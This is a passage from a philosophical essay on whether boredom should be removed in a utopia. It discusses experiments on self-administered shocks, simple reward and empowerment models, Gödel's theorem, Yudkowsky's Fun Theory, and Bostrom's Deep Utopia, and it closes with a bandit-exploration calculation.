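A critic could also drop the perceptual claim and list the losses directly: the man learns nothing, responds to nobody and remembers little. This avoids the circular reasoning, but the objection then no longer depends on boredom, since it would be just as strong if the man had never been able to feel bored. Boredom is useful in this argument only as a guide to losses that nobody has listed yet, and to be trusted for that, it must have been fairly reliable in cases where people can check it.

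### How reliable the alarm is

The simplest theory of boredom is that it signals a need for something new. Danckert and Elpidorou reject this as incomplete. People can find family meals meaningful week after week, while experimental art or a foreign language can be new to someone and mean nothing to them. They also argue that complete unpredictability bores people for much the same reason monotony does, because neither offers anything to learn. So a bored person may need more order in their surroundings rather than more variety.

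Danckert and Elpidorou report an experiment in which two groups of people had only their thoughts for entertainment. One group sat in an empty room, and the other sat in a room with things to do, such as a half-finished Lego puzzle, which they could see but were not allowed to touch. The second group was more bored. Danckert and Elpidorou suggest that the objects raised the participants' expectations. Williams could reply that people who are barred from touching a puzzle have a poor relation to it. Still, if boredom measures the gap between what people want and what they get, it reveals little about how good their situation is, because a change in their expectations could make them bored in a good situation or content in a bad one.

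*Just think* (Wilson, Reinhard and colleagues, 2014) provides the best-known evidence that people will accept something unpleasant to escape boredom. In its 11 studies, people spent 6 to 15 minutes alone with nothing to do but think. In one study, participants first rated several stimuli, including an electric shock. They then spent 15 minutes entertaining themselves with their thoughts, and could press a button to receive the shock again. The analysis covered 42 people who had said that they would pay to avoid another shock. Of these, 12 of the 18 men (67 per cent) and 6 of the 24 women (25 per cent) gave themselves at least one. Wilson and colleagues concluded that most people seem to prefer doing something, even something negative, to doing nothing.

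Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014), in *Is thinking really aversive?*, re-examined the data and disagreed. They pointed out that 57 per cent of the 42 never pressed the button and only 17 per cent pressed it more than twice. The shock was also mild, rated 4.12 on average on a nine-point scale where 5 was neutral. When the researchers asked the 18 who had pressed the button why, 14 mentioned curiosity or interest and 4 mentioned boredom. In seven of the other studies, 190 people rated the thinking period, on average, as somewhat enjoyable and somewhat boring.

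Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) replied in *Would you fund this movie?* that curiosity was an odd explanation, since everyone had already felt the shock. They also noted that people are poor judges of their own motives. Depending on the study, 32 to 54 per cent of participants admitted to breaking the rules, for example by using their phones.

Later experiments have not settled the question. In *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, between 63 and 89 per cent of participants shocked themselves, but helping them to think pleasant or unpleasant thoughts made no significant difference to how often they did it. Escape from bad thoughts is therefore unlikely to be the main motive. Danckert and Elpidorou cite other studies in which people made to feel bored shocked themselves more often than people made to feel sad, which points to boredom in particular.

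If boredom drove people to press the button, it led them to choose badly, because they left a mildly pleasant situation for something they had said they would pay to avoid. If curiosity drove them, the studies show less about boredom than people usually suppose. In either case, the results don't suggest that quiet thought is a bad way to spend 15 minutes.

In ordinary life, boredom is often a false alarm. Cheshire Calhoun describes a graduate student who was bored by a dissertation she thought worth writing. Fok adds a traveller who looks forward to a holiday for weeks and is bored once he gets there, and says that she herself gets excited about an article for a project she loves, then is bored after a few pages. Calhoun explains boredom as a wish to escape from any situation in which there is something one should be doing and a way one should be doing it. This would explain why bored people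 rarely turn to something better. Someone putting off a deadline tends to scroll through bad news on his phone rather than go for a run, because a run is one more thing he should do.

If Calhoun is right, boredom responds to pressure and can be strongest in the activities people value most. A utopia where everybody is supposed to be having a marvellous time might bore its inhabitants for the same reason that the holiday bored the traveller. They might never be bored if nothing was expected of them, however little their utopia contained.

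People and animals can also fail to get bored when they are missing something worthwhile. Fok thinks that crochet never bores her because it makes no demands, and she describes it as adding no wider meaning to her life. That is a doubtful example, since a restful hobby may be worth having. A better one is a man who spends nine hours at a slot machine without getting bored, and wishes the next day that he had gone to his daughter's concert. The rat wired to stimulate its brain by pressing a lever is a better example still, because its loss is easy to verify. It passes up food while it presses the lever, and it shows no sign of boredom.

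Boredom still has some value as evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that people get bored in 60 per cent of empty activities and 20 per cent of worthwhile ones. Being bored then triples the odds that an activity is empty. Not being bored halves those odds, because it happens in 40 per cent of empty activities and 80 per cent of worthwhile ones. If engineers removed the capacity for boredom, nobody would be bored in either kind of activity, so the absence of boredom would no longer change the odds. A civilisation that has removed boredom therefore can't cite its lack of boredom as a sign that its way of life is good.

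### A model of reward without improvement

*Against Against Boredom* uses a small model to explain why someone might object to removing boredom even though the removal would feel good. An agent estimates *V*, the number of future states that it could still reach, and acts to make *V* as large as possible. If it dies, *V* is zero. It learns which actions work from a reward, *R*, which is pleasant when *V* goes up and unpleasant when *V* goes down. The essay then allows for a constant, *c*:

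*R* = (change in *V*) + *c*

The agent may eventually reach a local maximum, a position from which every small step makes *V* smaller. If it stays there, *V* stops changing and *R* equals *c*, so *c* determines what staying there is like. The essay suggests that *c* is well below zero for humans, because people suffer greatly from boredom. Editing out boredom amounts to raising *c*.

Suppose that *V* starts at 100, rises to 140 and then 160, and stays there.

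| Step | *V* | Change in *V* | *R* if *c* = −5 | *R* if *c* = +5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | +40 | 35 | 45 |
| 2 | 160 | +20 | 15 | 25 |
| 3 | 160 | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| 4 | 160 | 0 | −5 | 5 |

After another hundred steps on the plateau, the agent with the negative constant has received another −500 of reward, and the other agent another +500. *V* is 160 for both. The essay concludes that eliminating boredom is wrong because it improves people's feelings but not their well-being.

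That conclusion depends on treating *V* as well-being, and a defender of bliss would say that *R* matters and *V* is only a means to it. *V* is roughly what a system for freedom tries to maximise, so the model shows why someone who already values freedom would object to the edit, but it gives nobody else a reason to value freedom.

*V* is also an odd basis for objecting to the repeated hour. It counts the states that an agent *could* reach, whether or not the agent ever reaches them, so people who choose to repeat the hour with a whole galaxy open to them have an enormous *V*. By this measure, their routine is a problem only if it gradually closes off their options.

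To explain what a negative *c* might be for, the essay also refers to simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse step to escape a local maximum and find something higher. But a constant can't do this by itself, because it is added to every option. On the plateau at 160, an agent with *c* = −5 gets −5 for staying and −15 for a step that lowers *V* by 10. With *c* = +5, the figures are 5 and −5. The reward for staying is 10 higher in both cases, so an agent that simply prefers the higher reward will stay, however miserable it is.

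One of the essay's readers suggested that boredom makes people accept temporary losses for the boost that follows. This does not follow from the model as it stands either. With *c* = −5, dropping from 160 to 150 and climbing back yields −15 and then +5, a total of −10, the same as standing still for two steps. Accepting a temporary loss would help only if the agent felt gains more strongly than losses.

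Boredom starts to matter once the model has another rule, such as one that makes the agent try something at random whenever its last reward was below zero. The bored agent then leaves the plateau and may fall to 150 and may find a route to 210, while the contented agent stays at 160 forever. Raising *c* therefore leaves *V* unchanged on the day of the edit but may greatly reduce it later. This objection is more serious than the one the essay bases on its model, because even a defender of bliss might care about it if the undiscovered states included better kinds of bliss.

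### Removing what nobody fully understands

The essay's other argument appeals to Chesterton's fence, the rule that a reformer should not take down a fence until she knows why somebody put it there. On this argument, people should not meddle with boredom until they are quite sure why they dislike it so much. In the discussion, *Utopic Nightmares* accepted this but replied that the proposal was never meant for the present, and that people could wait until they knew all the consequences. On that reading, the rule delays the removal of boredom but doesn't forbid it.

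Pearce's work suggests a different reply. He argues that natural selection favours whatever helps genes to spread, even when that makes people miserable. A complete account of how boredom helped people's ancestors to leave descendants would therefore explain why boredom exists without showing that it does anyone any good now. So understanding the purpose of boredom matters less than knowing what would happen without it, and present theories don't help much with that. Danckert and Elpidorou leave open what exactly counts as a departure from the Goldilocks zone, and they report that boredom has no reliable physiological signature, so an engineer trying to remove only boredom would not know exactly what to remove.

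The greatest risk is getting stuck. Another participant in the discussion argued that the only way to recognise a local maximum is to move far enough away from it, and that a species that stops looking for improvements will be in trouble when its surroundings change, as the dinosaurs were. HedWeb's *Objections*, a set of replies to critics of Pearce's programme, takes this risk seriously, but answers that even a second-rate paradise would be far better than the present and that people could get stuck without any engineering. It remarks that some people, in a sense, want to be stuck in paradise. It also argues that boosting dopamine should widen the range of things people find rewarding, and so make them less likely to get stuck. Drugs that block dopamine tend to reduce novelty-seeking, which gives this some support. But the dopamine argument applies only to people who still find some things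 more rewarding than others, so it doesn't defend uniform bliss.

The case for caution is therefore strongest for changes that also remove the wish to reverse them. This applies even to direct control over boredom, which looks safer than deletion because people could always turn boredom back on. Someone who has turned it off feels no restlessness that might prompt her to reconsider, and in uniform bliss she would have no motive to turn it back on. A trial that ended automatically after a year would avoid this problem. Participants would get their boredom back whether they wanted it or not, and could then judge the year without it, although with minds that once again dislike repetition.

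## What is left to do when knowledge or freedom is complete

Unlike an optimiser for bliss, one that counts only knowledge or only freedom has no reason to get rid of boredom, so any boredom its success causes will remain.

### Having knowledge and gaining it

Someone who values knowledge may value having it or gaining it. The two normally go together, because people have to find things out before they can know them, but once every worthwhile question is answered, people can keep their knowledge but gain nothing more worth knowing. Suppose 1,000 worthwhile questions are still open, and a machine could answer them all tonight and put the answers into everybody's head. If only having knowledge counts, life from tomorrow on would be as good as it could get, whereas if only gaining it counts, nothing good would happen after tonight.

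An optimiser that maximises how much people know will leave them nothing more to learn. One that maximises how much they learn might release one answer a year for a thousand years, then wipe everyone's memory and start again, since each rediscovery counts as learning unless the specification rules that out.

In 1778 the German writer Gotthold Ephraim Lessing imagined God offering him either all truth or only the drive to search for it, with the condition that if he searched he would always go wrong. Lessing chose the search, but a patient waiting for a cure would choose the truth. The choice seems to depend on whether a person needs the answer or enjoys the search, and few people in a perfect world would need a cure.

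Knowledge could be complete without everyone knowing everything. If one mind knew it all and kept quiet, everybody else could go on learning. People already enjoy working out things that someone else knows. Students enjoy proving theorems that Euclid proved, and people do crosswords even though the setter has the solution.

### Williams on endless enquiry

Williams could see why some philosophers have pictured eternity as uninterrupted intellectual enquiry. Enquiry is absorbing, needs no further justification and seems to keep offering new perspectives. A person who loses herself in it at every moment can't be bored.

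Williams thought losing oneself was the problem. Someone who hopes to live for ever wants that endless life to be her own, and if the enquiry absorbs her so completely that nothing else about her matters, the enquirer could be anybody. He also doubted that the work would stay fulfilling. A biologist may love her research partly because of who she is. She may want to impress an old teacher, or have been curious about beetles since childhood. Williams thought it unreasonable to expect the research to satisfy her in the same way if it were all she could do or imagine doing. He thought people who study timeless things are under an illusion if they suppose their satisfaction is timeless too.

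Stuart Hampshire defended a more hopeful view in *Spinoza and the Idea of Freedom* (1960). On his reading of Spinoza, unconscious memories and outside causes determine most of what people want and believe. A person who follows an argument escapes these influences for a while, because each of her thoughts follows from the last by reason. She is then at her freest and most distinct as an individual.

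Williams replied that the content of one thought may explain why a certain conclusion comes next, but not why this person is still working on the problem instead of going to lunch. He also used Hampshire's own account against him. If unconscious memories give people their individual characters, then a mind that has escaped them may be very active, but it isn't distinctively that person's own. For example, two people who follow the same proof have much the same thoughts in the same order.

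This is a good objection to an endless life spent only on enquiry, but it has little force against a life with mathematics in the mornings and friends in the afternoons. Nor does it support a world where knowledge is complete, because that world removes even enquiry, the absorbing activity whose value Williams and Hampshire were arguing about.

### What Gödel's theorem leaves open

Perhaps enquiry could never finish. People who think that mathematics can't run out often cite Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem of 1931, which J. Barkley Rosser strengthened slightly in 1936. The theorem applies to any formal system (a set of axioms and rules of proof) that is consistent, contains basic arithmetic and has axioms that a computer program could list. Every such system can express a statement about whole numbers that it can neither prove nor disprove. Adding that statement as a new axiom leaves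 another one like it, because the theorem applies to the enlarged system too.

So nobody could complete arithmetic by writing down the right axioms once and leaving a machine to work out the consequences. This is an obstacle to complete knowledge, but the theorem doesn't show that any truth is unknowable, since another system may prove what the first one can't.

We can show that there are infinitely many truths without Gödel's theorems. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger proved that arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is complete, and that a mechanical method can decide every statement in it. It still has infinitely many theorems, such as 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + 2 = 3, but hardly anybody would want to spend eternity on them.

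The incompleteness theorem also doesn't guarantee an endless supply of interesting undecidable statements. Some are fascinating. In 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that the standard axioms of arithmetic can't prove Goodstein's theorem, which says that certain sequences that grow enormously at first always come back down to zero. But Gödel's own undecidable statement amounts, roughly, to "this system cannot prove this statement", and a mathematician who has understood the trick learns little from seeing it repeated on the next system.

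A given mind can also reach only some mathematical statements. If it can take in at most 1,000 symbols per statement, drawn from an alphabet of 50, it can consider about 10^1699 statements. This limit hardly matters in practice, because a mind that had considered a billion statements a second since the Big Bang would have got through fewer than 10^27. It might, however, run out of statements worth considering.

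### Minds that grow

In *Complex Novelty* (2008), Yudkowsky asks how long worthwhile activities would last. He starts with Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* whose human mind runs on a computer. Peer has written over three hundred comic operas, proved new results in group theory and studied the brain for sixty-seven years. Now he carves table legs, and has made 162,329 of them. The software he uses to manage his own mind occasionally gives him a new vocation, and he finds each one completely absorbing. This horrifies Yudkowsky, above all because the latest leg taught Peer nothing he hadn't learned from the others.

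Yudkowsky considers a problem fun when it is neither trivial nor impossible for the mind attempting it. Learning uses up this fun. For example, a child who works out how to solve a Rubik's Cube discovers that a sequence of moves can swap a few pieces and leave the rest alone, and she can't discover that again on a bigger cube. Quick learners therefore get through any fixed set of problems sooner, but they also become able to solve problems that used to be impossible for them. Yudkowsky thinks a cleverer mind gains many more problems than it loses, much as humans have more ways to have fun than chimpanzees do.

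He argues that the supply of problems would be ample even if it grew only as the square of a mind's size, *N*². A mind that stayed at size 100 would have 10,000 problems and, solving one a month, would finish them in 833 years. Growing to size 101 would add 201 problems, or nearly seventeen years of work. So a mind that grew by one unit every sixteen years would never run out, provided that growing didn't make too many of its unsolved problems trivial.

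The answer thus depends on growth that never stops. Yudkowsky says he doesn't think there should be any maximum, but a civilisation with limited matter and energy would reach one. Growth also brings back Williams's dilemma, because a person may not care now about the problems a vastly larger mind will enjoy.

Yudkowsky finds a hint of an endless supply of new ideas in the Busy Beaver numbers. For each *N*, the Busy Beaver number is the largest number of steps that a simple computer with *N* internal states can run before it stops, if it starts with blank memory. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107. The fifth was believed to be 47,176,870 when Yudkowsky wrote, and an online collaboration proved it in 2024. No program can compute the whole sequence, and any list of true axioms that a program could generate settles only finitely many of its terms, so anyone who wants to keep finding terms will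 eventually need a new idea. Yudkowsky calls this suggestive but inconclusive, and he expects some readers to reply that they wouldn't enjoy an eternity of slightly larger machines.

In *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), an earlier essay he has since replaced, he proposed that people solve that problem by engineering their emotions, so that they would care about solving the new problems the way they now care about food. He admitted that this drive would still be arbitrary, but he thought the human love of fat was arbitrary too.

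A reader of *Complex Novelty* objects that the problems would be arbitrary. Once people can copy an insight from one brain to another, the reader argues, anyone who works it out the slow way is only pretending to have achieved something. The reader also doubts that nature offers enough real problems for everyone, and can't see why solving the *n*th irrelevant mathematical problem is any better than carving the *n*th table leg. People enjoy crosswords, so arbitrary problems can still be fun. But Yudkowsky's argument leaves out the reader's point that a problem can be new, hard and completely absorbing even if nobody needs the answer.

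### The size of the space of fun

Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Artificial Fun*, try to make the question exact. They define a function that takes a mind, *x*, and a piece of information, *y*, and is either true or false:

fun(*x*, *y*) is true if *x* can turn *y* into knowledge, and either *x* has never done so before or *x* enjoys the process.

A biologist who finds a new species of beetle by her usual methods has *novelty fun*. Someone who returns to a favourite painting in a different mood has *process fun*. Washing the dishes normally gives neither. The space of fun open to a mind is infinite if infinitely many pieces of information are fun for it. Ziesche and Yampolskiy say they can't prove that any human mind has an infinite fun space, and they think it almost certain that not all do.

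Their formula overestimates fun because it counts every new piece of information as fun if the mind can understand it, though they themselves point out that many new things are boring. By that rule, a telephone directory would provide thousands of hours of fun. The formula leaves out how much of what is new is also interesting.

The division into two kinds of fun is more useful. Ziesche and Yampolskiy argue that enhanced people who found all the old challenges too easy would still have novelty fun, while someone who knew everything would have only process fun, because nothing would be new to her. Their example of process fun is Leonhard Euler, who found a new proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers about two thousand years after Euclid had proved it. But a proof is also knowledge, so someone who knew everything would already have known Euler's.

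The reviewer at steve.blog denies that knowledge could ever be complete. He argues that each idea recombines earlier ones, so the possibilities multiply faster than anyone can explore them. Twenty ideas give more than a million combinations, though most are useless. Bostrom partly agrees in a passage the review quotes. He thinks people who try to represent a changing world, and not only its timeless laws, have a better chance of never running out of material. But he adds that other minds and mechanisms would make such discoveries far more efficiently than people could.

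Running out of discoveries is a different problem from being bad at making them. A physicist could have endless fascinating questions and still feel that her work was pointless, because a machine would have answered each one before she finished reading it. She might be bored, or she might happily restore old motorcycles instead. If discovery was what mattered, she has lost it either way. Boredom is therefore at most a symptom of what is wrong with the knowledge utopia, which is that nobody can discover anything or that nobody's discoveries make any difference.

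### Keeping every option open

Freedom is harder to define. In *Empowerment* (2005), Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv gave a formal measure of something close to the number of futures still open to a person. An agent's *empowerment* is the greatest amount of information that its next *n* actions could carry about the state it will then observe. In symbols:

*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S*)

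Here *A* is the sequence of actions, *S* is the resulting state, and *I* is the number of bits by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the state. The maximum is over every way the agent could choose its actions. If an action always has the same effect, *E* is log₂ of the number of different states the agent can reach in *n* steps. An agent that can only press buttons that do nothing has an empowerment of zero.

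Maximising empowerment can produce sensible behaviour, such as keeping a pole balanced, because an agent can do less once the pole has fallen. But an agent could also find itself in a hall with four doors that lead to the lives of a surgeon, a violinist, a farmer and a parent, where each door locks for good behind anyone who goes through. From the hall it can reach five states in one step, since it can stay or enter any of the four rooms, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. Inside a room it can reach only that room, so its empowerment is log₂ 1, which is zero.

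An agent that maximises empowerment will therefore stay in the hall for ever. Adding a fifth door would raise its score to about 2.6 bits, even if the door led to a torture chamber that nobody would choose.

If the doors didn't lock and the agent looked two steps ahead, it could reach all five states from anywhere, so it would have no reason to prefer the hall. The problem comes from choices that rule out others, and people care a great deal about many of these. For example, a surgeon spends years training that she could have spent practising the violin, and parents can't undo having a child.

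A person waiting in the hall would soon be bored, and her boredom would be useful because it might drive her through a door. But the problem is that she never does any of the things that make the options worth having, not that she is bored. With magazines, she would be less bored but would still miss all four lives. A defender of freedom could count the lives that people freely choose and go on to live, but would then no longer be asking for as many open options as possible.

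### When every aim is achieved

Freedom can also mean the power to get what one wants. If that power were complete, every wish would be fulfilled at once. In the autumn of 1826, when John Stuart Mill was twenty and had hoped for five years to reform the world, he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the changes in institutions and opinions that he wanted could happen at that instant. He realised that he would not, and fell into months of dejection, as he recalls in his *Autobiography* (1873).

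He feared that the flaw lay in life itself. He wondered whether pleasures would stop being pleasures if the reformers succeeded and everybody became free and comfortable, because nobody would have to struggle for them. He also worried that music would run out. An octave has only five tones and two semitones, few of their combinations are beautiful, and he supposed that composers had already found most of those.

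People often quote Mill's question without his answer. Two years later he read Wordsworth's poems and found that he took a pleasure in natural beauty and quiet feeling that had nothing to do with struggle. He thought this pleasure would still be a source of happiness when the greater evils had gone. He also concluded that people become happy only by aiming at something other than their own happiness. This second conclusion is less comforting, because people in a world where all aims had been achieved would have to find new ones.

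Mill's crisis is weak evidence about boredom. He had achieved none of his aims when it began. He describes something closer to depression than boredom, since he was indifferent to almost everything and didn't long for something more absorbing.

William James came closer to testing the idea when he visited Chautauqua, which he describes in *What Makes a Life Significant* (1899). It was a summer settlement in New York State with lectures, a choir of seven hundred voices, every kind of sport, and no poverty, drunkenness or crime. He went for a day and stayed for a week, delighted by how easy everything was. When he left, he was astonished to feel relieved, and even to long for something savage. He decided that Chautauqua was too tame and lacked strenuous effort and danger.

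James evidently wasn't bored at Chautauqua. He judged it afterwards, as a visitor, and part of what he missed was the sight of other people struggling. Bostrom warns, in another line quoted by steve.blog, that interesting times are often horrible for those who live through them, and that an uneventful future can be a great place to live. James also partly corrected himself. On a train to Buffalo, he saw a man working high up on an iron scaffold and realised that ordinary labourers show heroism every day. But he still thought hardship wasn't enough, and that a life becomes significant when a person pursues an ideal with courage and endurance. If he was right, Chautauqua's people needed an ideal to pursue rather than more varied entertainment, which they already had plenty of.

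### Nothing left but games

Bernard Suits thought that people in a perfect world could still play games. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A runner could reach the finishing line sooner by cutting across the grass, but she keeps to the track because there would be no race without the rule against shortcuts.

In Suits's Utopia, machines supply anything on request, nobody is ill or unkind, and scientists have answered every question. One inhabitant, John Striver, is tired of leisure and wants to build houses. Another, William Seeker, wants to do science and refuses to look up the answers. Both turn down an easier way to get the result because they value the activity, so by Suits's definition both are playing games. Suits concluded that only game-playing would remain and that it is therefore the ideal of existence.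 He thought even art would disappear, because it depends on hopes, fears and failures. That seems doubtful for a string quartet, and people could still go for a walk with a friend, which isn't a game because it isn't an attempt to overcome an obstacle.

At the end of the book, the Grasshopper has a vision of what would happen next. The utopians decide that their lives aren't worth living if all they do is play games. They persuade themselves that hand-built houses are better than the machines' houses and that the old scientific problems still need solving. Eventually they ban the machines, and after a while nobody remembers that carpentry and science were games.

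These people can't bear being useless, but they aren't bored, since their games can be as varied and difficult as they like. Neither an aversion to boredom nor a rule demanding constant novelty would have revealed this problem. Boredom may be the first sign that people have lost their purpose, as it is for Striver, but they can cure the boredom and still have no purpose.

### Bostrom's solved world

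In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a utopia in which people have complete science and almost complete power. He calls this condition "post-instrumental" because no practical purpose requires human effort, and people can also reshape human nature as they wish. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains how this goes beyond the end of paid work. When machines do all the jobs, people face only what Bostrom calls *shallow redundancy*, and they can still exercise to keep fit and study languages. Under *deep redundancy*, even these efforts become unnecessary, because tiny robots can condition a person's muscles while she sleeps and a machine can write a language straight into her brain.

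People who found this dull could remove their boredom, but Kirkus Reviews quotes Bostrom's view that doing so "would incur an ethical cost". He therefore also considers whether the life would really be uninteresting, whatever people felt about it.

He concedes that if interest comes from discovering important things, each extra year of a long life will probably add less of it. But he points out that this already happens. He tells his imaginary students that nothing in his lectures is likely to interest them as much as the toy xylophone they got when they turned one. Most adults don't think their lives have been getting worse since then. Some do miss their childhood, but he suggests they may really be missing the people who looked after them.

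Bostrom also separates goods that people use up from goods that renew themselves. A reader might exhaust Shakespeare after decades of study, but she can always make more tea. The 162,330th cup, on her 200th birthday, may be worth no less to her than one she drank a century earlier. That number is one more than Peer's total of table legs, probably on purpose. Bostrom treats the repeated cups as a lasting pleasure, whereas Yudkowsky saw the repeated carving as the work of a mind that had stopped living.

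The two disagree because they judge activities by different standards. Yudkowsky wants an activity to teach a person something, but tea teaches almost nothing after the first few cups, and people don't drink it to learn. Bostrom goes on to suggest that fulfilment, unlike interest, may be something a person can have enough of. If so, a utopian could be completely fulfilled by year 200 and lose nothing by making no further progress.

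In his view, even a life that had stopped developing needn't be monotonous. He compares it to a living kaleidoscope, which keeps producing new patterns according to fixed rules. Whether that is enough depends on whether novelty matters at the level of the patterns or of the rules, and the comparison doesn't settle this. Peer could likewise say that no two of his table legs have the same grain. Bayesian Investor (2024) reports that the book's long discussion of interestingness mainly convinced him that he was confused about it.

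Renewable pleasures don't make people less redundant, so Bostrom also proposes artificial purposes. Machines could design tasks that stretch people's enhanced abilities. People could climb Everest on foot even though a machine would carry them up. They could keep up rituals or honour their ancestors' wishes. Arena Magazine mentions a "gift of purpose", in which a friend needs something only one particular person can give.

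That last idea is better than it may sound, because some goods depend on who provides them, and technology doesn't make that person redundant. A bride who asks her brother to sing at her wedding wants him to do it even if better singers are available, and a machine with a perfect voice can't take his place.

In *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky notes that to help someone you love, you must give her something she badly wants and couldn't otherwise get, which seems to require that she be unhappy if you fail. He considered allowing a small, managed amount of unhappiness into paradise for this reason, but wasn't sure it was worth it.

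### Doubts about the remedies

Scott Alexander, the author of Astral Codex Ten, finds some of these purposes gimmicky. His example is a scheme from the book in which one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest. The climber does prevent some sadness, but only because someone arranged for it to be there. This complaint doesn't apply to the sister at the wedding, since she didn't start wanting her brother to sing to give him something to do.

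Alexander also doubts that sport would survive. If scientists understood genetics and training well enough, a computer could predict exactly how much each weightlifter would lift in two years. The gold medal would go to whichever of a few perfectly suited athletes never missed a session, and one of them might lose because he missed a session for his mother's funeral. If people had artificial bodies, the owner of the best body would win, and any remaining contest would be over what counts as cheating.

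Chess gives some reason to be more hopeful. Computers have been stronger than the best human players for about two decades, and huge numbers of people still play. But chess players don't know in advance who will win, and Alexander's weightlifters would. The weightlifters could agree not to ask the computer for the result. Suits thought every game needs unnecessary obstacles, and this would be one more, less strange than some that athletes already accept. They might find it harder to forget that they could have looked up the answer.

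The same problem is worse for religion. Bostrom suggests that no machine can go to church or fast on a believer's behalf. Alexander replies that a superintelligent civilisation might find out which religion, if any, is true. Worship would lose its point if none were. If one were true and people knew exactly what each prayer achieved, he says, going to church would be like doing one's taxes.

Critics of such worlds may have unstated motives. Bayesian Investor suspects that some belong to an elite that does well now and can't tell whether it would keep its position in a utopia. That could explain why they look for faults, but it doesn't show that the faults aren't there. The problem Alexander describes for weightlifters, for example, would exist no matter who raised it.

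Hammerton raises a more basic difficulty. On a prominent theory he attributes to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, and the inhabitants of a solved world could not do that. Bostrom answers that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough, and that utopians would have better opportunities for this than anyone alive today. He adds that pleasure and beauty might make up for any missing meaning. Hammerton objects that this requires an account of how much pleasure outweighs how much meaning, which Bostrom doesn't give. A measure of boredom couldn't provide one either, because the inhabitants would be fully entertained whether or not the pleasure outweighed the missing meaning.

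Alexander's favorite proposal, which Bostrom mentions only in passing, is to create zones where utopia doesn't operate, so that a climber who falls into a crevasse really can die there. Alexander asks what should happen if she then shouts that she has changed her mind. If rescuers come, the danger was never quite real. If they don't, she has given up an option that everyone outside the zone still has, and a system that ranks worlds by open options would count the zone as a loss even if every climber had asked for it.

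## Whether variety has value of its own

A civilisation could have love, purpose and real discovery, but only one instance of each, repeated for ever. Anyone who thinks this would be a loss places some value on variety itself. Yudkowsky thinks almost everything would be lost. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he imagines a mind that has nearly all of human morality but lacks the desire to avoid repetition. It works out one superb experience and replays it throughout the reachable universe until the end of time.

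This mind is much closer to us than a machine that makes paperclips. It cares about kindness and beauty, so the experience it picks presumably has plenty of both. The only thing it doesn't care about is whether the next hour is like the last. Yudkowsky concludes that a single omission like this can destroy all the value in the future, though he says not every omission would.

He claims that humans value variety for its own sake, and that a future without it would be worth almost nothing, however good each hour was. A person could accept the first claim and reject the second. She might occasionally swap the best hour for a slightly worse one, for variety, and still think that a universe full of the best hour would be very good.

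### Between breathing and thinking

Yudkowsky accepts some kinds of repetition. *In Praise of Boredom* points out that nobody wants to get bored with breathing, even though it involves the same few movements for decades. He exempts things so simple that people can't avoid repeating them, provided they support something more interesting, and some very general activities, such as thinking. A scientist who got bored with changing her beliefs in response to evidence, and instead believed whatever she read on an internet forum, would be making a mistake. The habit of learning from evidence stays the same, but it can lead to an immense number of different discoveries.

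On this view, novelty matters at the middle level, where people choose games, songs and conversations. Roughly, something counts as novel there if a person can still learn from it, which was not true of Peer's table legs.

Yudkowsky illustrates the levels with a chess computer that has feelings. It is content because every game seems different to it. Then it gains access to its own program and sees that the same routines evaluate every position and sort the moves. Yudkowsky admits to a small, unreasonable fear that understanding intelligence would do this to him. He doesn't expect it to, because he already knows in outline how learning works and still enjoys learning. A mind that could edit itself might also stop noticing its own routines.

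The computer's games didn't change when it read its code, so whether a life is repetitive depends on the level at which we describe it. Yudkowsky therefore needs a reason for choosing the middle level. One of his readers proposes a simpler rule, that people don't get bored with a means to something else. Players of *Super Mario Bros.*, for example, don't tire of jumping, because they jump to get somewhere. But the rule exempts too much, since tightening the same bolt on an assembly line is a standard example of a boring job even though it is a means to a car and a wage.

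People also value some repetition at the middle level, and another reader gives sexual fidelity as an example. Yudkowsky could reply that a marriage is a general arrangement with room for thousands of different conversations. That reply doesn't work for a couple who go back to the same restaurant every anniversary and order the same meal, because they go for the repetition.

Defining novelty as learning has a harder problem. Suppose a mathematician suddenly sees why a theorem is true, and a machine replays that experience repeatedly, erasing her memory before each replay. She learns something new every time, so her life meets the definition, yet it is exactly the kind of future Yudkowsky warns about. To object to it, he needs to care about variety in the history as a whole, not only about what is new to the person living through it.

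He doesn't claim that every intelligent species would share the human standard. Aliens with a stricter aversion to repetition might look at one day in one human life and feel no need to see the rest. Their civilisation would look chaotic to humans, because nobody would stick with a game long enough to get good at it.

### Whether any capable agent would get bored anyway

Perhaps nobody needs to include an aversion to boredom in a value specification, because any capable agent would acquire one. Tim Tyler, who disputed the point with Yudkowsky online, calls boredom a basic drive that will appear in practically any system with goals. An agent that gets stuck doing one thing will often fail to get what it wants, and one that has to do science and build spaceships has to explore. Tyler says a gold-mining machine would never tire of digging but would get bored with research that had stopped producing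 results. He thinks human boredom is a rough version of this, a signal that people have exhausted the opportunities nearby.

Yudkowsky agrees that nearly every agent has a reason to explore, but argues that the exploring tapers off, as it does for his hypothetical paperclip machine.

A calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Mathematicians call such choices "bandit problems", after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. *Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits* (2015) deals with a version that has unlimited options, where at each step the agent either returns to an option it has tried or draws a new one at random. Suppose an agent has 1,000,000 periods. Each option has a fixed worth between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and one try reveals it exactly. The agent tries *n* options and then spends the remaining periods on the best of them.

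A new option is worth 1/2 on average, and the best of *n* options is worth *n*/(*n* + 1) on average. The expected total is therefore:

*n*/2 + (1,000,000 − *n*) × *n*/(*n* + 1)

This is highest when *n* + 1 is the square root of 2 × 1,000,001, which makes *n* about 1,413.

| Options tried | Expected total | Share of time spent repeating the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 909,087 | 99.999% |
| 100 | 990,050 | 99.99% |
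| 1,413 | 998,587 | 99.86% |
| 10,000 | 994,901 | 99% |
| 100,000 | 949,991 | 90% |
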